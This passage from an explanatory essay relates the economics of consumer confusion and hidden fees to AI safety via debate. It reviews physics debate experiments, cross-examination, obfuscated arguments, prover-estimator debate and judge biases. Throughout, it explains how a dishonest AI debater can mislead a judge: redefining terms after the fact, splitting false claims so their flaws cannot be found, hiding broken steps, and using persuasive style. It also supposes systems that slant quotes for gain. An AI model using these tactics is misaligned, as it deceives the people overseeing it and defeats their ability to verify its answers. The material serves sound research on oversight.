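Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. A customer who understands the trap becomes a customer who profits from it, at the expense of those who don't. When only a share α of guests overlook the extras, Hilton has to charge 100 − 20α for the room. At α = 0.8 the room costs $84. An informed guest pays $94 in all, counting the inconvenience, and an unaware one pays $104. At α = 0.4 the room costs $92, and an informed guest would pay $102, so she would rather go to a hotel that openly charges $100 in total. The general condition is that hiding the fees can persist if α exceeds

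e / p̄,

where e is the cost of avoiding the extras and p̄ is the most a firm can charge for them. In the hotel example that is 10/20, or half the guests.

The result requires that some customers don't think about the extras. If everyone were merely uninformed, they would assume the worst about any price a firm hid, and firms would reveal their prices to avoid the suspicion. Gabaix and Laibson cite surveys in which half of British bank customers said they had no idea what their bank charged for common services, and only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer. Customers learn, and the bank fees they pay fall the longer they stay, but new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new fees.

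In a zero-sum debate, the opponent does gain by exposing a trap. Hilton's guest stays because her room is cheap, but a judge who discovers that a debater has tricked her gains nothing comparable by siding with that debater. Suppose an honest debater wins 80% of the time when there is no trap and 30% when there is one that nobody mentions. Explaining the trap uses up space, so the honest debater wins 70% of the time if the judge follows the explanation and only 20% if she doesn't. Explaining it is therefore worthwhile whenever she has more than a one in five chance of following. If she follows 60% of the time, explaining the trap raises the honest debater's win rate from 30% to 50%, but the liar still wins 50% of debates instead of the 20% he would win without a trap. These figures are invented, and the calculation, like everything said here about judges, is a new and untested derivation.

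The curse can return when systems benefit from slanting what they say. In the computing-time example, one system might quote fewer hours than the project needs and recover them through optional extras. If the other system warned the company about the extras, the company would accept the low quote and decline the extras, and the system that gave the warning would gain nothing.

### A word whose meaning comes later

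Early in a debate, a judge may accept a definition, or a way of dividing the question into parts, because it looks harmless. This is much like signing a contract. How she expects the debaters to use what she accepted corresponds to the imaginary action, and how a debater later uses it corresponds to the real action.

This happened in 2019, when a research team at OpenAI ran assigned-side debates between people on tricky physics questions. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often set the framework by dividing the problem in the wrong way, then filled in the parts with statements that were each true. The other debater found this hard to rebut.

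The team therefore made the debaters state their claims side by side and then narrow the debate to one disputed claim at a time. That exposed another problem, which a question about prime numbers illustrates. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but a dishonest debater says there are five, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. It can defend the first count by listing 2, 3 and 5, or the second by listing 5 and 7, depending on which one its opponent disputes. Each count is defensible, and the judge has no reason to object to the word "between" when she first reads it. The debater can count 5 twice because it decides what "between" means only after learning which half is under attack.

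The terms were harder to define in the physics debates. One question concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, and that water therefore spills over the edge. The first step is true only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, and the second follows only if it means the ice and the air together. Whichever step the honest debater disputed, the dishonest debater could choose the meaning that made that step true.

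The liar's gain from waiting is easy to work out if the honest debater may dispute only one of the two steps and the judge decides on that step alone. If both debaters know the meaning, the honest one picks the false step and always wins. If the liar has chosen a meaning at random and kept it secret, the honest debater has to guess which step is false and wins half the time. If the liar can choose the meaning after the honest debater has picked a step, the honest debater never wins.

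The judge can't rule against a debater just for being ambiguous. The debaters had about 250 characters to introduce ideas that were new to her, so the honest one was ambiguous too. The honest debater could ask what a word meant before choosing what to attack. This works for a single word, but with many unclear terms, the questions and answers soon take more attention than the judge has.

### Asking an earlier copy

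The team responded with a rule it called cross-examination. A copy of an AI debater can be saved when it makes a statement. The opponent may later question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued, and quote its replies to the judge.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a copy of its opponent whether the displacement includes the air. If the copy says it includes only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy says it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases, because the air escapes and doesn't sink lower. A debater whose copies give different answers has contradicted itself, and the judge can see that without knowing any physics. If a debater refuses to answer but relies on the term later, its opponent can quote the refusal. Most of the questioning happens outside the main debate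 and takes none of the judge's time.

In theory the gain is large. If debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends what a simple judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are too long for anyone to write out. The practical evidence is thinner. The team found the rule promising in several debates, but that falls short of a measured rise in judges' accuracy. People can't be copied, so the team had to imitate the rule, either by returning to the disputed statement and replaying the debate from there or by questioning a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point.

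The rule also has weaknesses. A debater may find ways to be vague that commit it to nothing without looking evasive. It also has an incentive to be unpredictable to its opponent but perfectly predictable to its own copies, and the team suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable. An opponent could also abuse the rule by asking a question so obscure that two honest copies would answer it differently.

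The team added another rule for decompositions that mislead as a whole. A debater may accept every part and still dispute whether the parts support the conclusion. The judge then doesn't have to foresee how a framework will be used, because the opponent can raise the issue once its use becomes clear.

### The judge's goals stay the same

The borrower's tastes change between signing and paying, whereas the judge wants the right answer throughout and errs only in forecasting the argument. This doesn't rule out exploitation, because in Eliaz and Spiegler's analysis the wrong forecast causes it, but it does change the remedy. A borrower who knows his weakness wants a contract that restricts his later choices, while the judge mainly needs to know what a definition will be used for before she accepts it.

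The two cases also differ in who makes the later choice. The card company sets every fee in advance, and the customer harms herself by what she does afterward. In the prime-number debate, the debater makes the later choice, as if a bank could decide what "late" meant after the payment had arrived. Cross-examination therefore binds the debater, whereas the commitment contract binds the buyer. A debater also has little use for a menu, because it usually faces one judge and doesn't have to separate naive judges from sophisticated ones.

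One kind of later choice does belong to the judge. She may accept a doubtful point for the sake of argument, meaning to come back to it, and never do so. Eliaz and Spiegler's closest example is a credit card company that sends a cheque to customers who agree to a free trial of an insurance plan. Customers may keep the cheque even if they cancel the plan, and they sign up because they expect to cancel. Once they have the insurance, they start to take the risks seriously and keep it. Suppose one in five of the points a judge accepts provisionally hides a trap that she would find if she went back to it. If she expects to return to 90% of these points but returns to only 30%, she expects to miss a trap on 2% of them and misses one on 14%. The borrower's remedy fits better here. The judge could refuse in advance to give a verdict until she has gone back to every provisional point on her list.

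## Does an opponent who looks for the flaw protect the judge?

A debate opponent can win by exposing a broken step, whereas nobody in Spiegler's market has a reason to show the customer a bank's worst fee. How much the opponent helps the judge depends on how often it can find the broken step.

### Who chooses the step that the judge reads?

Against the earlier liar with one broken step in ten, a judge who checks one random step of each argument is right 55% of the time. Now let r be the probability that the honest opponent finds a broken step and shows it to her. Suppose that she always recognises it, and that she goes back to random checks when the opponent finds nothing. Her accuracy is

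r + 0.55(1 − r),

which is 100% if the opponent always finds a broken step, 77.5% if it does so half the time, and 55% if it never does. Like the other figures for judges in this section, these are new, untested derivations.

The choice of sample matters just as much in the market, where banks that can steer a customer's attention leave her with almost nothing. Spiegler notes that the model reduces to ordinary Bertrand competition if she instead knows that she will use exactly one service and checks that one. In the debate, a liar who could choose which of its own steps the judge reads would always pick a flawless one, reducing the judge's accuracy to 50%.

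If a tenth of the steps are broken and the opponent can recognise a broken step, checking 22 at random gives it a 90% chance of finding one. But if only one step in 1,000 is broken and the opponent can check 100 steps, r is 0.1 and the judge is right about 55% of the time.

The judge also has to recognise the flaw when she sees it. GPT-4.1 caught only 14% of broken steps. A judge who did the same and otherwise guessed at random would be right 57% of the time even with a perfect opponent, though a good explanation of the flaw should raise that rate.

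The liar can also attack a sound step of the honest argument. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts the attack 20% of the time and picks a side at random when both arguments seem flawed. Her accuracy at r = 0.5 then drops from 77.5% to 67%.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano led the physics debates described in the previous section. In *Debate update* (2020), they reported that even under their new rules, a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the argument's conclusion is false, but the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being the flawed one.

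Their recipe for such arguments is simple in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that seems 50% likely to be true, then asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it's "A implies F", because a true statement can't imply a false one. Otherwise it's A. Anyone who is unsure about A can't tell which of the two to attack. The debater then splits each of them in the same way, using new statements B and C, to get four claims of which exactly one is false. It can keep doubling the number of claims indefinitely.

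The table shows how this affects an opponent who has time to check ten claims, assuming the judge tosses a coin if the opponent finds no flaw.

| Rounds of splitting | Number of claims | r | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 32 | 31% | 66% |
| 7 | 128 | 8% | 54% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1% | 50.5% |

A critic trained to search for errors could raise r for ordinary mistakes, but it would need far more computation to do so here.

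Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a number so large that nobody has been able to factor it, although quick tests show that it isn't prime. The honest debater presents the result of such a test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest one picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't reliably say which, because being able to do so would let it factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step in the honest proof must be wrong but that it can't tell which.

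Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a real judge. Checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so a failure to find an error in the proof is stronger evidence than a failure to factor the number.

Judges had no such clue in the physics questions. As far as the team could tell, every question it had been studying allowed an obfuscated argument, and honest arguments for the same questions could look much the same. Two honest arguments had around 30 parts each with less than half of the structure written out. In the parts that were simple enough to judge, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% certain. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano call probably unreasonable. Small doubts add up, so if 30 independent steps must all hold, the conclusion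 is 74% likely when each step is 99% certain, but only 29% likely when each is 96% certain.

Checking a few steps hardly helps. Suppose half the arguments a judge sees are sound and half have one broken step among their 1,000. If she checks 50 steps and finds nothing wrong, the chance that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to 51%.

An honest debater can be sure of a conclusion without being able to find the flaw in an argument against it, because people and AI models learn a lot from experience. An expert who has solved hundreds of similar problems may be right to feel 90% confident but have no argument that a layperson could check step by step. A dishonest debater can also divide the problem so that the expert's experience doesn't help find the error.

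The evidence is limited because the team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Obfuscation was also less obviously useful to the liar in free-form debates, where other tactics such as ambiguity and evasion were already available.

Still, the finding undermines the hope that debate can settle very hard problems. The proofs that support this hope assume debaters with unlimited computing power. With limited debaters, Barnes and Christiano conclude, we can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, so it must either be short or robust enough to fail only if many of its steps are wrong. And if the debaters could check every step, they could simply write out their arguments in full and let a model trained to imitate the judge look for errors.

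### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat these steps on that subclaim, and so on, until a human judges the last one directly.

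In each round, Alice also gains reward if Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses reward if her prediction is wrong. Bob's reward changes by the opposite amount.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. One of them is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. His estimates can depend on one another, so he can add that if the first nine are true, the tenth must be false. This keeps his estimates consistent with his view that the main claim is false.

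If the judge rules on the next subclaim and the reward is proportional to Bob's error, Alice gains nothing on average. Suppose she claims that Bob's 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Claiming that 90% is too high reverses the signs. Bob still has no better idea of where the flaw is, so r is still low, but Alice gains nothing by hiding it.

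If Alice is honest and Bob lies about the main claim, the truth must appear in some later round, either in Bob's own estimates or in the human's final judgment. Alice then collects a reward, and rewards grow enough from round to round that this one outweighs everything she may have lost earlier.

### Stable and unstable arguments

A dishonest Bob can misuse the same estimates. Suppose the main claim and all ten subclaims are true, but Bob says the main claim is false and again gives each subclaim 90%. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each subclaim, so Alice gains little by challenging any one of them. To prevent this, the protocol requires honest arguments to be stable.

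An argument is stable to degree ρ if its conclusion has a probability of at most ρ·ε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

The ten-step argument has a ρ of 10. If exactly one step is wrong each time, and each step is equally likely to be the wrong one, then each is wrong only 10% of the time but the conclusion always fails. Now suppose that 60 out of 90 studies of a drug show that it works. Fifteen of those 60 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most studies show it works. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim fails at most 4% of the time, so ρ is 4. A chain of 90 steps with the same chance of error in each could fail up to 90% of the time.

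Whether a majority is stable depends on its margin. In an example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, 50 of 99 papers support a claim, so one bad paper among the 50 overturns the majority, and the opponent has to check them all.

Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They leave open how often such evidence exists in practice, and someone still has to judge whether the evidence is independent.

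### What the protocol guarantees

An honest Alice can secure a minimum reward if her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim she raises. If she lies, Bob has a strategy that uses computation comparable to hers and keeps her expected reward close to zero, even if her argument is unstable. Because only the honest guarantee requires stability, a true but unstable argument may earn nothing, which makes the protocol less useful but doesn't reward lying.

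Bob may need far more computation than "comparable" suggests when Alice uses many subclaims at once. In the proof, the bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3n), where n is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims, about 33,000 for five and over a billion for ten. Alice therefore has to use only a few subclaims per round, although she can continue for many rounds.

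The guarantee also applies on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. It assumes that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds the best reply to it, which may be hard to achieve in training.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the 2026 protocol mentioned earlier, removes the last two limitations. Bob no longer estimates probabilities. He can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors, which makes her lose at once, or pick a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers support a claim when most don't. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must then be false examples, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching one if he picks from them at random.

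In general, Bob stays on the trail of a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, which gives r a minimum value of

1/ρᵈ

over d rounds. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64. A lying Alice could therefore win 63 out of 64 debates, but an honest Alice would win all of them, so honesty is still the better strategy. And because an honest Alice never loses, a single loss proves that she lied. Repeating the debate about 190 times would catch a lie with 95% probability. If each round had 99 subclaims, checking every branch would instead take almost a million judgments.

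The paper also proves that no protocol of this kind can do much better if it can only ask for human judgments and can't see the process that produces them. For a chain in which every step must hold, ρ is the number of steps, so the honest side can do little better than search at random. Barnes and Christiano had reached much the same conclusion from their experiments.

### Is the problem solved?

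Beth Barnes praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but she didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Jacob Pfau asked why, since debaters needn't benefit from lying under the protocol. Barnes answered that this had never been the hard part, because a judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty is that the judge would then also reject honest arguments that look the same, and Barnes thinks the new protocol doesn't solve the examples from the physics debates.

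She reads the stability condition as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Irving agreed with her overall assessment. He thought debate experiments since the original paper had been too small to detect the problem, and he hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to test for obfuscation.

Barnes acknowledges that the problem could turn out to be rare, either because her recipe doesn't work for every claim or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She thinks the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. To find out whether the problem is rare, she favours experiments in which well-trained judges must reach the right answer very reliably, not just beat a baseline.

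Pfau suggested testing questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof. The honest one would then have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use, and it isn't clear what independent evidence for that would look like.

This exchange was about flaws that neither debater can locate, but a liar might also plant a flaw and know where it is. Irving says the protocol assumes two debaters with similar abilities, ideally the same model, with Bob able to see Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is a stronger model, she may be able to steer the debate in ways Bob can't defend against.

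### What the protocols assume about the judge

The judge has much less to do in these protocols than in an ordinary debate. She rules on one small claim at the end and, in the version that Brown-Cohen and Irving describe, also says whether Bob's estimates fit together. She doesn't have to compare two long arguments or decide which of a thousand steps to check. A judge who can read only one step is good enough, provided that she judges it correctly.

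Even this can be hard for a judge. Barnes and Christiano got poor verdicts from workers hired online, partly because some weren't paying attention. They then accepted only people who answered all five questions of a critical-reasoning test correctly.

In the mathematics, the judge is a function that gives a fixed answer to every question, and the truth of a larger claim must follow from her answers about its parts. A judge swayed by format fails this condition whenever two wordings of the same argument lead her to opposite conclusions. Alice chooses the wording of every subclaim, so she can exploit this.

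Charlie Steiner raised a similar objection in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Suppose people judge claims with a positive tone to be probable and claims with a negative tone to be improbable. Bob could try to predict their verdicts, but those verdicts may contradict one another.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into two subclaims that must both be true, and words them so attractively that the judge would accept each one 80% of the time. If Bob predicts 80% for both, he implies that the main claim is at least 60% likely, which contradicts his earlier statement that it is false. If he predicts lower numbers, the judge's verdict will tend to go against him. He can avoid both losses only by saying from the start that the false claim is at least 60% likely.

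Irving replied that debate is a shortcut for a much longer process in which people examine every branch of an argument. If their judgments are systematically biased, even the full process can give the wrong answer. He thinks some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error, but calls this a big issue that needs more work.

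## How complex do the models predict that offers and arguments become?

Barnes and Christiano's recipe lets a dishonest debater double the number of claims in its argument as often as it likes. The economic models predict less extreme complexity, but they do predict that sellers will make offers harder to judge than necessary. An offer can be hard to judge for three reasons, and a change in the market can strengthen one without affecting the others.

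| Source of difficulty | In a market | In a debate |
|---|---|---|
| The format itself is hard to compare | Two mortgages, each with six separate fees | Two long technical proofs |
| The two formats differ | One price with sales tax and one without | A numbered proof and an appeal to expert opinion |
| The terms vary from part to part | A bank with free transfers and a huge overdraft fee | An argument with ninety sound steps and ten broken ones |

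Spiegler's model, in which the buyer checks one service, is about varying terms. Piccione and Spiegler's model covers the other two, but only for two sellers. *Price Competition with Consumer Confusion* (Chioveanu and Zhou, 2011) extends the analysis to any number of sellers.

### Difference and difficulty

In Chioveanu and Zhou's model, identical sellers each choose a price and a simple or complex format for it. Buyers can always compare two simple prices. A fraction δ of buyers can't compare a simple price with a complex one, and a fraction κ can't compare two complex prices. With two sellers, a buyer who can't compare the prices picks a seller at random.

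If both sellers always used the simple format, undercutting would push the price to zero, and either could then profit by confusing a few buyers. If both always used the complex format, either could usually gain by switching to the simple one. So unless δ and κ are equal, the sellers mix formats, and how they mix depends on which is larger.

When difference confuses more buyers than difficulty (δ > κ), each seller uses the complex format with probability

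δ/(2δ − κ).

At this probability, the two formats confuse the same number of buyers on average. Sellers therefore charge the same range of prices in both, so buyers can't infer anything about the price from the format.

When difficulty confuses more buyers (κ > δ), the probability is

δ/κ,

and every complex price is higher than every simple one, as in Piccione and Spiegler's cutoff equilibrium. The table applies these formulas to a market where 40% of buyers can't compare across formats.

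| Buyers who can't compare two complex prices (κ) | Use of the complex format | Each seller's profit | Are complex prices higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.10 | No |
| 20% | 67% | 0.13 | No |
| 40% | 100% | 0.20 | Sellers use no simple prices |
| 80% | 50% | 0.30 | Always |
| 100% | 40% | 0.32 | Always |

Sellers use the complex format half the time in both the first row and the fourth, but they earn three times as much in the fourth, so counting complex offers is a poor way to measure the harm they do. Sellers use the complex format less once κ passes 40% because a rival who uses it is already charging a lot, so a seller can charge a fairly high price in the simple format and still win the buyers who compare.

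Chioveanu and Zhou also consider buyers who decide whether comparing is worth the effort. In their example, two formats are equally simple, and the cost of comparing them is spread evenly across buyers from 0 to 1. In equilibrium about 90% of buyers don't compare, because doing so would save them only about 0.10 on average. So even a perfectly rational buyer may choose at random.

This explanation doesn't work when complex prices are always higher, because a rational buyer would notice the pattern and choose the simple offer. Chioveanu and Zhou think the pattern can persist where people buy too rarely to learn it, as with mortgages, but probably not in supermarkets.

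### Adding more sellers

With more than two sellers, Chioveanu and Zhou's buyer first discards every offer she can see is more expensive than another, then chooses among the rest without regard to price. If there are only two formats and many sellers, a seller can't avoid competition by choosing a different format, because some rival will be using the same one. Sellers therefore rely more on the complex format, and with very many sellers they use it almost all the time.

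In one of the paper's examples, only 5% of buyers can't compare a simple price with a complex one, but nobody can compare two complex prices. Assuming that confused buyers don't favour either format, the formulas give these results:

| Number of sellers | Use of the complex format | Combined profit of all sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0.0975 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.0991 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.0993 |
| 10 | 59% | 0.0799 |

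Since the sellers have no costs, their combined profit equals the average price that buyers pay. Adding a third and fourth seller raises this price by about 2%. Adding more lowers it again, towards 0.05 when there are very many sellers. The complex format becomes more common throughout, so complexity can rise while prices fall.

In another example, no buyer can compare across formats and 90% can't compare two complex prices. The average price is then about 0.91 with two sellers, falls to 0.90 with three, and rises very slightly as more enter, so buyers gain almost nothing from the added competition.

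In Bruce Carlin's 2009 model of retail finance, complexity also rises with the number of sellers. Kalayci (2011) explains in *Essays in Behavioral Industrial Organization* that when there are more sellers, each has fewer well-informed buyers to compete for and more to gain from confusing buyers.

All these models assume that the sellers offer the same thing. Hefti, Liu and Schmutzler (2020), in *Preferences, Confusion and Competition*, show that two sellers of different products may prefer not to confuse buyers. Suppose 100 travellers are choosing between a family hotel and a business hotel, and only ten are nearly indifferent. Confusing the travellers would make some of the other 90 unsure, so more of them would respond to a small price cut and the hotels would have to compete harder. If both are similar business hotels, most travellers are already nearly indifferent. Confusion gives many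 of them a mistaken but firm preference, so the hotels can charge more.

Hefti and colleagues' result for the first case holds only if the mistakes are small compared with the real differences in taste. A debate judge is probably closer to the second case, because she wants the true answer and doesn't mind which debater defends it.

### Two sellers, three sellers

In laboratory markets, researchers can separate confusion from real differences between products. Kalayci and Potters (2011), in *Buyer confusion and market prices*, ran markets with two sellers and two buyers over 30 rounds. Each product had a quality between 60 and 100. A seller could state it as one number or split it into up to five attributes, which buyers had to multiply by different weights and add up. Buyers had 15 seconds to work out which product was better value.

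Buyers chose wrongly about 30% of the time, though these mistakes cost them only about 6% of what they could have earned. They made far more mistakes when at least one seller had split its quality into several attributes, but further splitting made little difference. This may be why sellers used an average of only 2.6 out of five attributes, and used fewer as the rounds went on.

Sellers charged about two points more for each one-attribute increase in the market's average number of attributes. Kalayci and Potters also ran markets with computerised buyers that always chose the better offer. The number of attributes had no effect on prices in those markets, which suggests that sellers in the main experiment charged more because buyers were confused, and weren't just using complexity as a signal to keep prices high.

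Kalayci later added a third seller to this market and to another in which sellers split the price into up to three fees. The two experiments had 160 participants in total.

| | Split quality, 2 sellers | Split quality, 3 sellers | Split price, 2 sellers | Split price, 3 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of attributes or fees | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Average price paid | 37.2 | 23.7 | 23.1 | 16.8 |
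| Wrong choices | 29% | 31% | 8% | 12% |
| Buyer's average gain | 45.8 | 62.2 | 63.8 | 69.5 |

Adding a third seller lowered prices but did not change complexity. This goes against Carlin's prediction, and against Chioveanu and Zhou's prediction that extra sellers push the market towards complex formats. Kalayci suggests that confused buyers still avoided very costly mistakes, which limited what sellers could charge them, whereas in the models confused buyers ignore price altogether. However, the result covers only markets with two and three sellers. Crosetto and Gaudeul report that a 2012 experiment by Shchepetova found both more complexity and higher prices in markets with more firms.

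Crosetto and Gaudeul's own experiment studied differences between price formats, and its firms often cooperated by using different formats. They did so even though, when two firms shared a format and the third didn't, the simulated buyers who compared prices treated the third firm's price as higher than it was. Crosetto and Gaudeul based this behavior on an earlier experiment, in which people reacted to an unusual format as if it added up to 15% to the price. Two debaters with strictly opposed interests have no reason to cooperate in this way, so different formats in such a debate would need another explanation.

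### When complexity comes with something useful

The newest of these experiments suggests why complexity lasts in some markets and fades in others. In *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets*, Fehr and Wu (2025) ran 20-round markets with six sellers. Each seller posted a headline price for a basic product and could add features, each with its own value and price. Buyers saw these features only if they took the time to look, which cost them money.

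In markets where the extras were worth more to buyers than they cost to produce, complexity stayed high for all 20 rounds, and sellers kept about a third of the total gains from trade. In about 40% of cases, buyers looked at the extras of at most one product. Sellers expected buyers to look at only about three of a product's six extras, and listed the worst extras last.

In other markets the extras added no value and only divided the product into more pieces. Half of these markets stayed complex. In the other half, buyers noticed that complicated products were usually worse and avoided them, so complexity faded and buyers ended up with almost all the gains. Buyers had no reason to avoid complicated products in the markets with useful extras, where products with more features were usually better. When buyers could see each product's overall value immediately, prices fell to cost within a few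 rounds.

By analogy, a judge could learn to distrust long arguments if length served only to confuse her. But if honest arguments are often long because they contain more evidence, that rule would make her reject many of them, and a liar's long argument wouldn't stand out. Like the other statements about debate in this section, this derivation is new and untested.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret, since a complicated product may also be a better one. Fehr and Wu cite a 2017 study by Célérier and Vallée in which financial products with more attractive headline returns were also more complex, riskier for customers, and sold at higher mark-ups. This fits the idea of an offer with one generous part and several poor ones. Chioveanu and Zhou cite a study of American index funds, where average prices rose between 1995 and 1999 as more funds entered. Kalayci considers it an open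 question whether confusion contributed to that rise. However, Fehr and Wu also cite a 2017 study by Chiles in which sellers who hid surcharges damaged their reputations.

### Five predictions for debate

Experimenters would have to measure the arguments as well as the verdicts to test what the models imply for debate. Each of these predictions holds only under its stated assumptions.

1. If no style is easier to compare than the others, both sides mix styles, and style doesn't reveal who is lying. This follows from weighted regularity in Piccione and Spiegler's model, and it matches the case in Chioveanu and Zhou's where difference confuses more than difficulty. It assumes that either answer can appear in any style and that debaters choose their styles without seeing each other's. A program that sees only the style of two arguments should then do no better than chance at picking the false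 one.

2. If some styles are harder to compare whatever the other side uses, the false side uses them more. This comes from the same two models, in the cases where high prices go with complex formats, and it assumes that the judge infers nothing from style. If she learned to distrust difficult styles, the liar would have to imitate the honest debater. The evidence from markets is weak. Kalayci and Potters found that sellers of the worse product split its quality only slightly more often than sellers of the better one. In Kalayci's markets with split prices, expensive sellers chose more fees when computerised buyers followed Carlin's model, but the results with human buyers were mixed.

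3. A liar puts its falsehood into a few badly broken steps instead of many slightly weak ones. This comes from Spiegler's one-sample rule and assumes that the judge checks only a few steps and recognises a broken one when she reads it. If she overlooks small weaknesses, the liar should spread them out instead. If she reads from the beginning and stops early, it should put the broken steps after the point where she stops, as Fehr and Wu's sellers did with their worst extras. An experimenter could fix the total amount of falsehood in an argument and let the debater decide where to put it.

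4. As more systems compete, their arguments become more complex or more uneven. Chioveanu and Zhou's model predicts more use of difficult styles, while Spiegler's predicts a wider gap between the best and worst parts of each argument. Both assume that the systems profit from slant, as in the computing-time example, and the laboratory evidence on complexity is divided.

5. If one style is comparable with every other, complexity doesn't rise, however many systems compete. This comes from Piccione and Spiegler's Proposition 1, which concerns two sellers, and from Chioveanu and Zhou's model, where sellers give up the complex format as δ falls to zero. The universal style must remain comparable with any new style that a debater might invent, and debaters must choose style and content together. In assigned-side debate, the liar would then lose whatever style it used, so it would have no reason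 to become more complex, but no reason to become simpler either.

The judge's accuracy alone is not enough to test the fourth prediction, because extra false answers lower it even if no debater changes style. Suppose one honest debater faces several equally false opponents, and everyone chooses at random between two incomparable styles. The judge discards any false argument in the honest debater's style and guesses among the rest. She is right 75% of the time against one false argument, 58% against two and 47% against three.

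### Why arguments don't grow forever

None of these models predicts that arguments will grow longer without limit. Piccione and Spiegler's sellers choose from a fixed list of formats. Chioveanu and Zhou's have only two, so complexity can't increase once every seller uses the complex one. In Spiegler's model, terms can't get more uneven than the best on half the services and the worst on the rest.

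A model predicts that arguments grow without limit only if they can be any length, each extra page makes them harder to compare, and the debater can add pages without penalty. Suppose a judge picks correctly when she can compare the arguments and tosses a coin when she can't. Her chance of being able to compare them is one half when the liar writes one page, and it halves with each page the liar adds. The liar then wins 25% of debates with one page, 37.5% with two and 43.75% with three. Each extra page helps the liar less than the one before, so even a small penalty per page eventually stops it from adding more. If the judge's impatience lowers the liar's chance of winning by five percentage points for each page after the first, the liar does best with three pages.

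Arguments would also get longer during training if the judge preferred long ones. She would reward the honest debater for length too, so longer arguments alone wouldn't show that a liar was trying to prevent a comparison.

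## Does presentation change the verdicts of human and AI judges?

In the price-format model, a debater's style matters only because it makes two arguments easier or harder to compare. Real judges may also find some styles more convincing in themselves. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, the study that gives each speech separate plans for content and style, tested whether four techniques sway people towards the side that uses them.

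### Detective stories with known culprits

The researchers used four short detective stories. In each debate, one AI system accuses the real culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect whom many earlier readers had blamed. Both must stick to the facts of the story, but the judge never sees the story itself.

Each story has one plain debate and 16 altered ones, which makes 68 in all. In an altered debate, one side uses a single technique in its accusation and rebuttal:

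- Anchoring: the debater keeps measuring everything against a fact from its opening speech.
- Fallacies: it reasons badly in one of seven familiar ways, such as offering a false choice between two options.
- Jargon: it describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms.
- Verbosity: it adds a second supporting reason, with its own facts.

Verbosity therefore changes more than the format, and a judge who responds to a second relevant reason isn't necessarily making a mistake. The other side's speeches are the same as in the plain debate, so that side can't point out the jargon or the fallacy, as a real opponent might.

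Each of 369 people judged one debate, with a bonus for finding the culprit. They chose the first speaker's side 66.9% of the time when that side used a technique and 49.7% when the other side did. The average shift towards the side using a technique is half of that gap, or 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for single techniques run from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None is statistically significant, since only about 75 people judged each technique, and there is no sign that the four differ.

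In the plain debates, however, judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than when that speaker used a technique. Compared with the plain debates, the whole shift came from techniques used by the second speaker. But only 72 people judged plain debates, so this result may be due to chance.

The table shows how often judges found the culprit. The last two figures for people are new estimates based on the study's published counts. They assume that each side used the techniques in about half of the altered debates that people judged.

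| | Plain debates | Honest side uses a technique | False side uses a technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51% | 60% | 43% |
| Six AI models | 54% | 78% | 28% |

### Debates chosen because they worked

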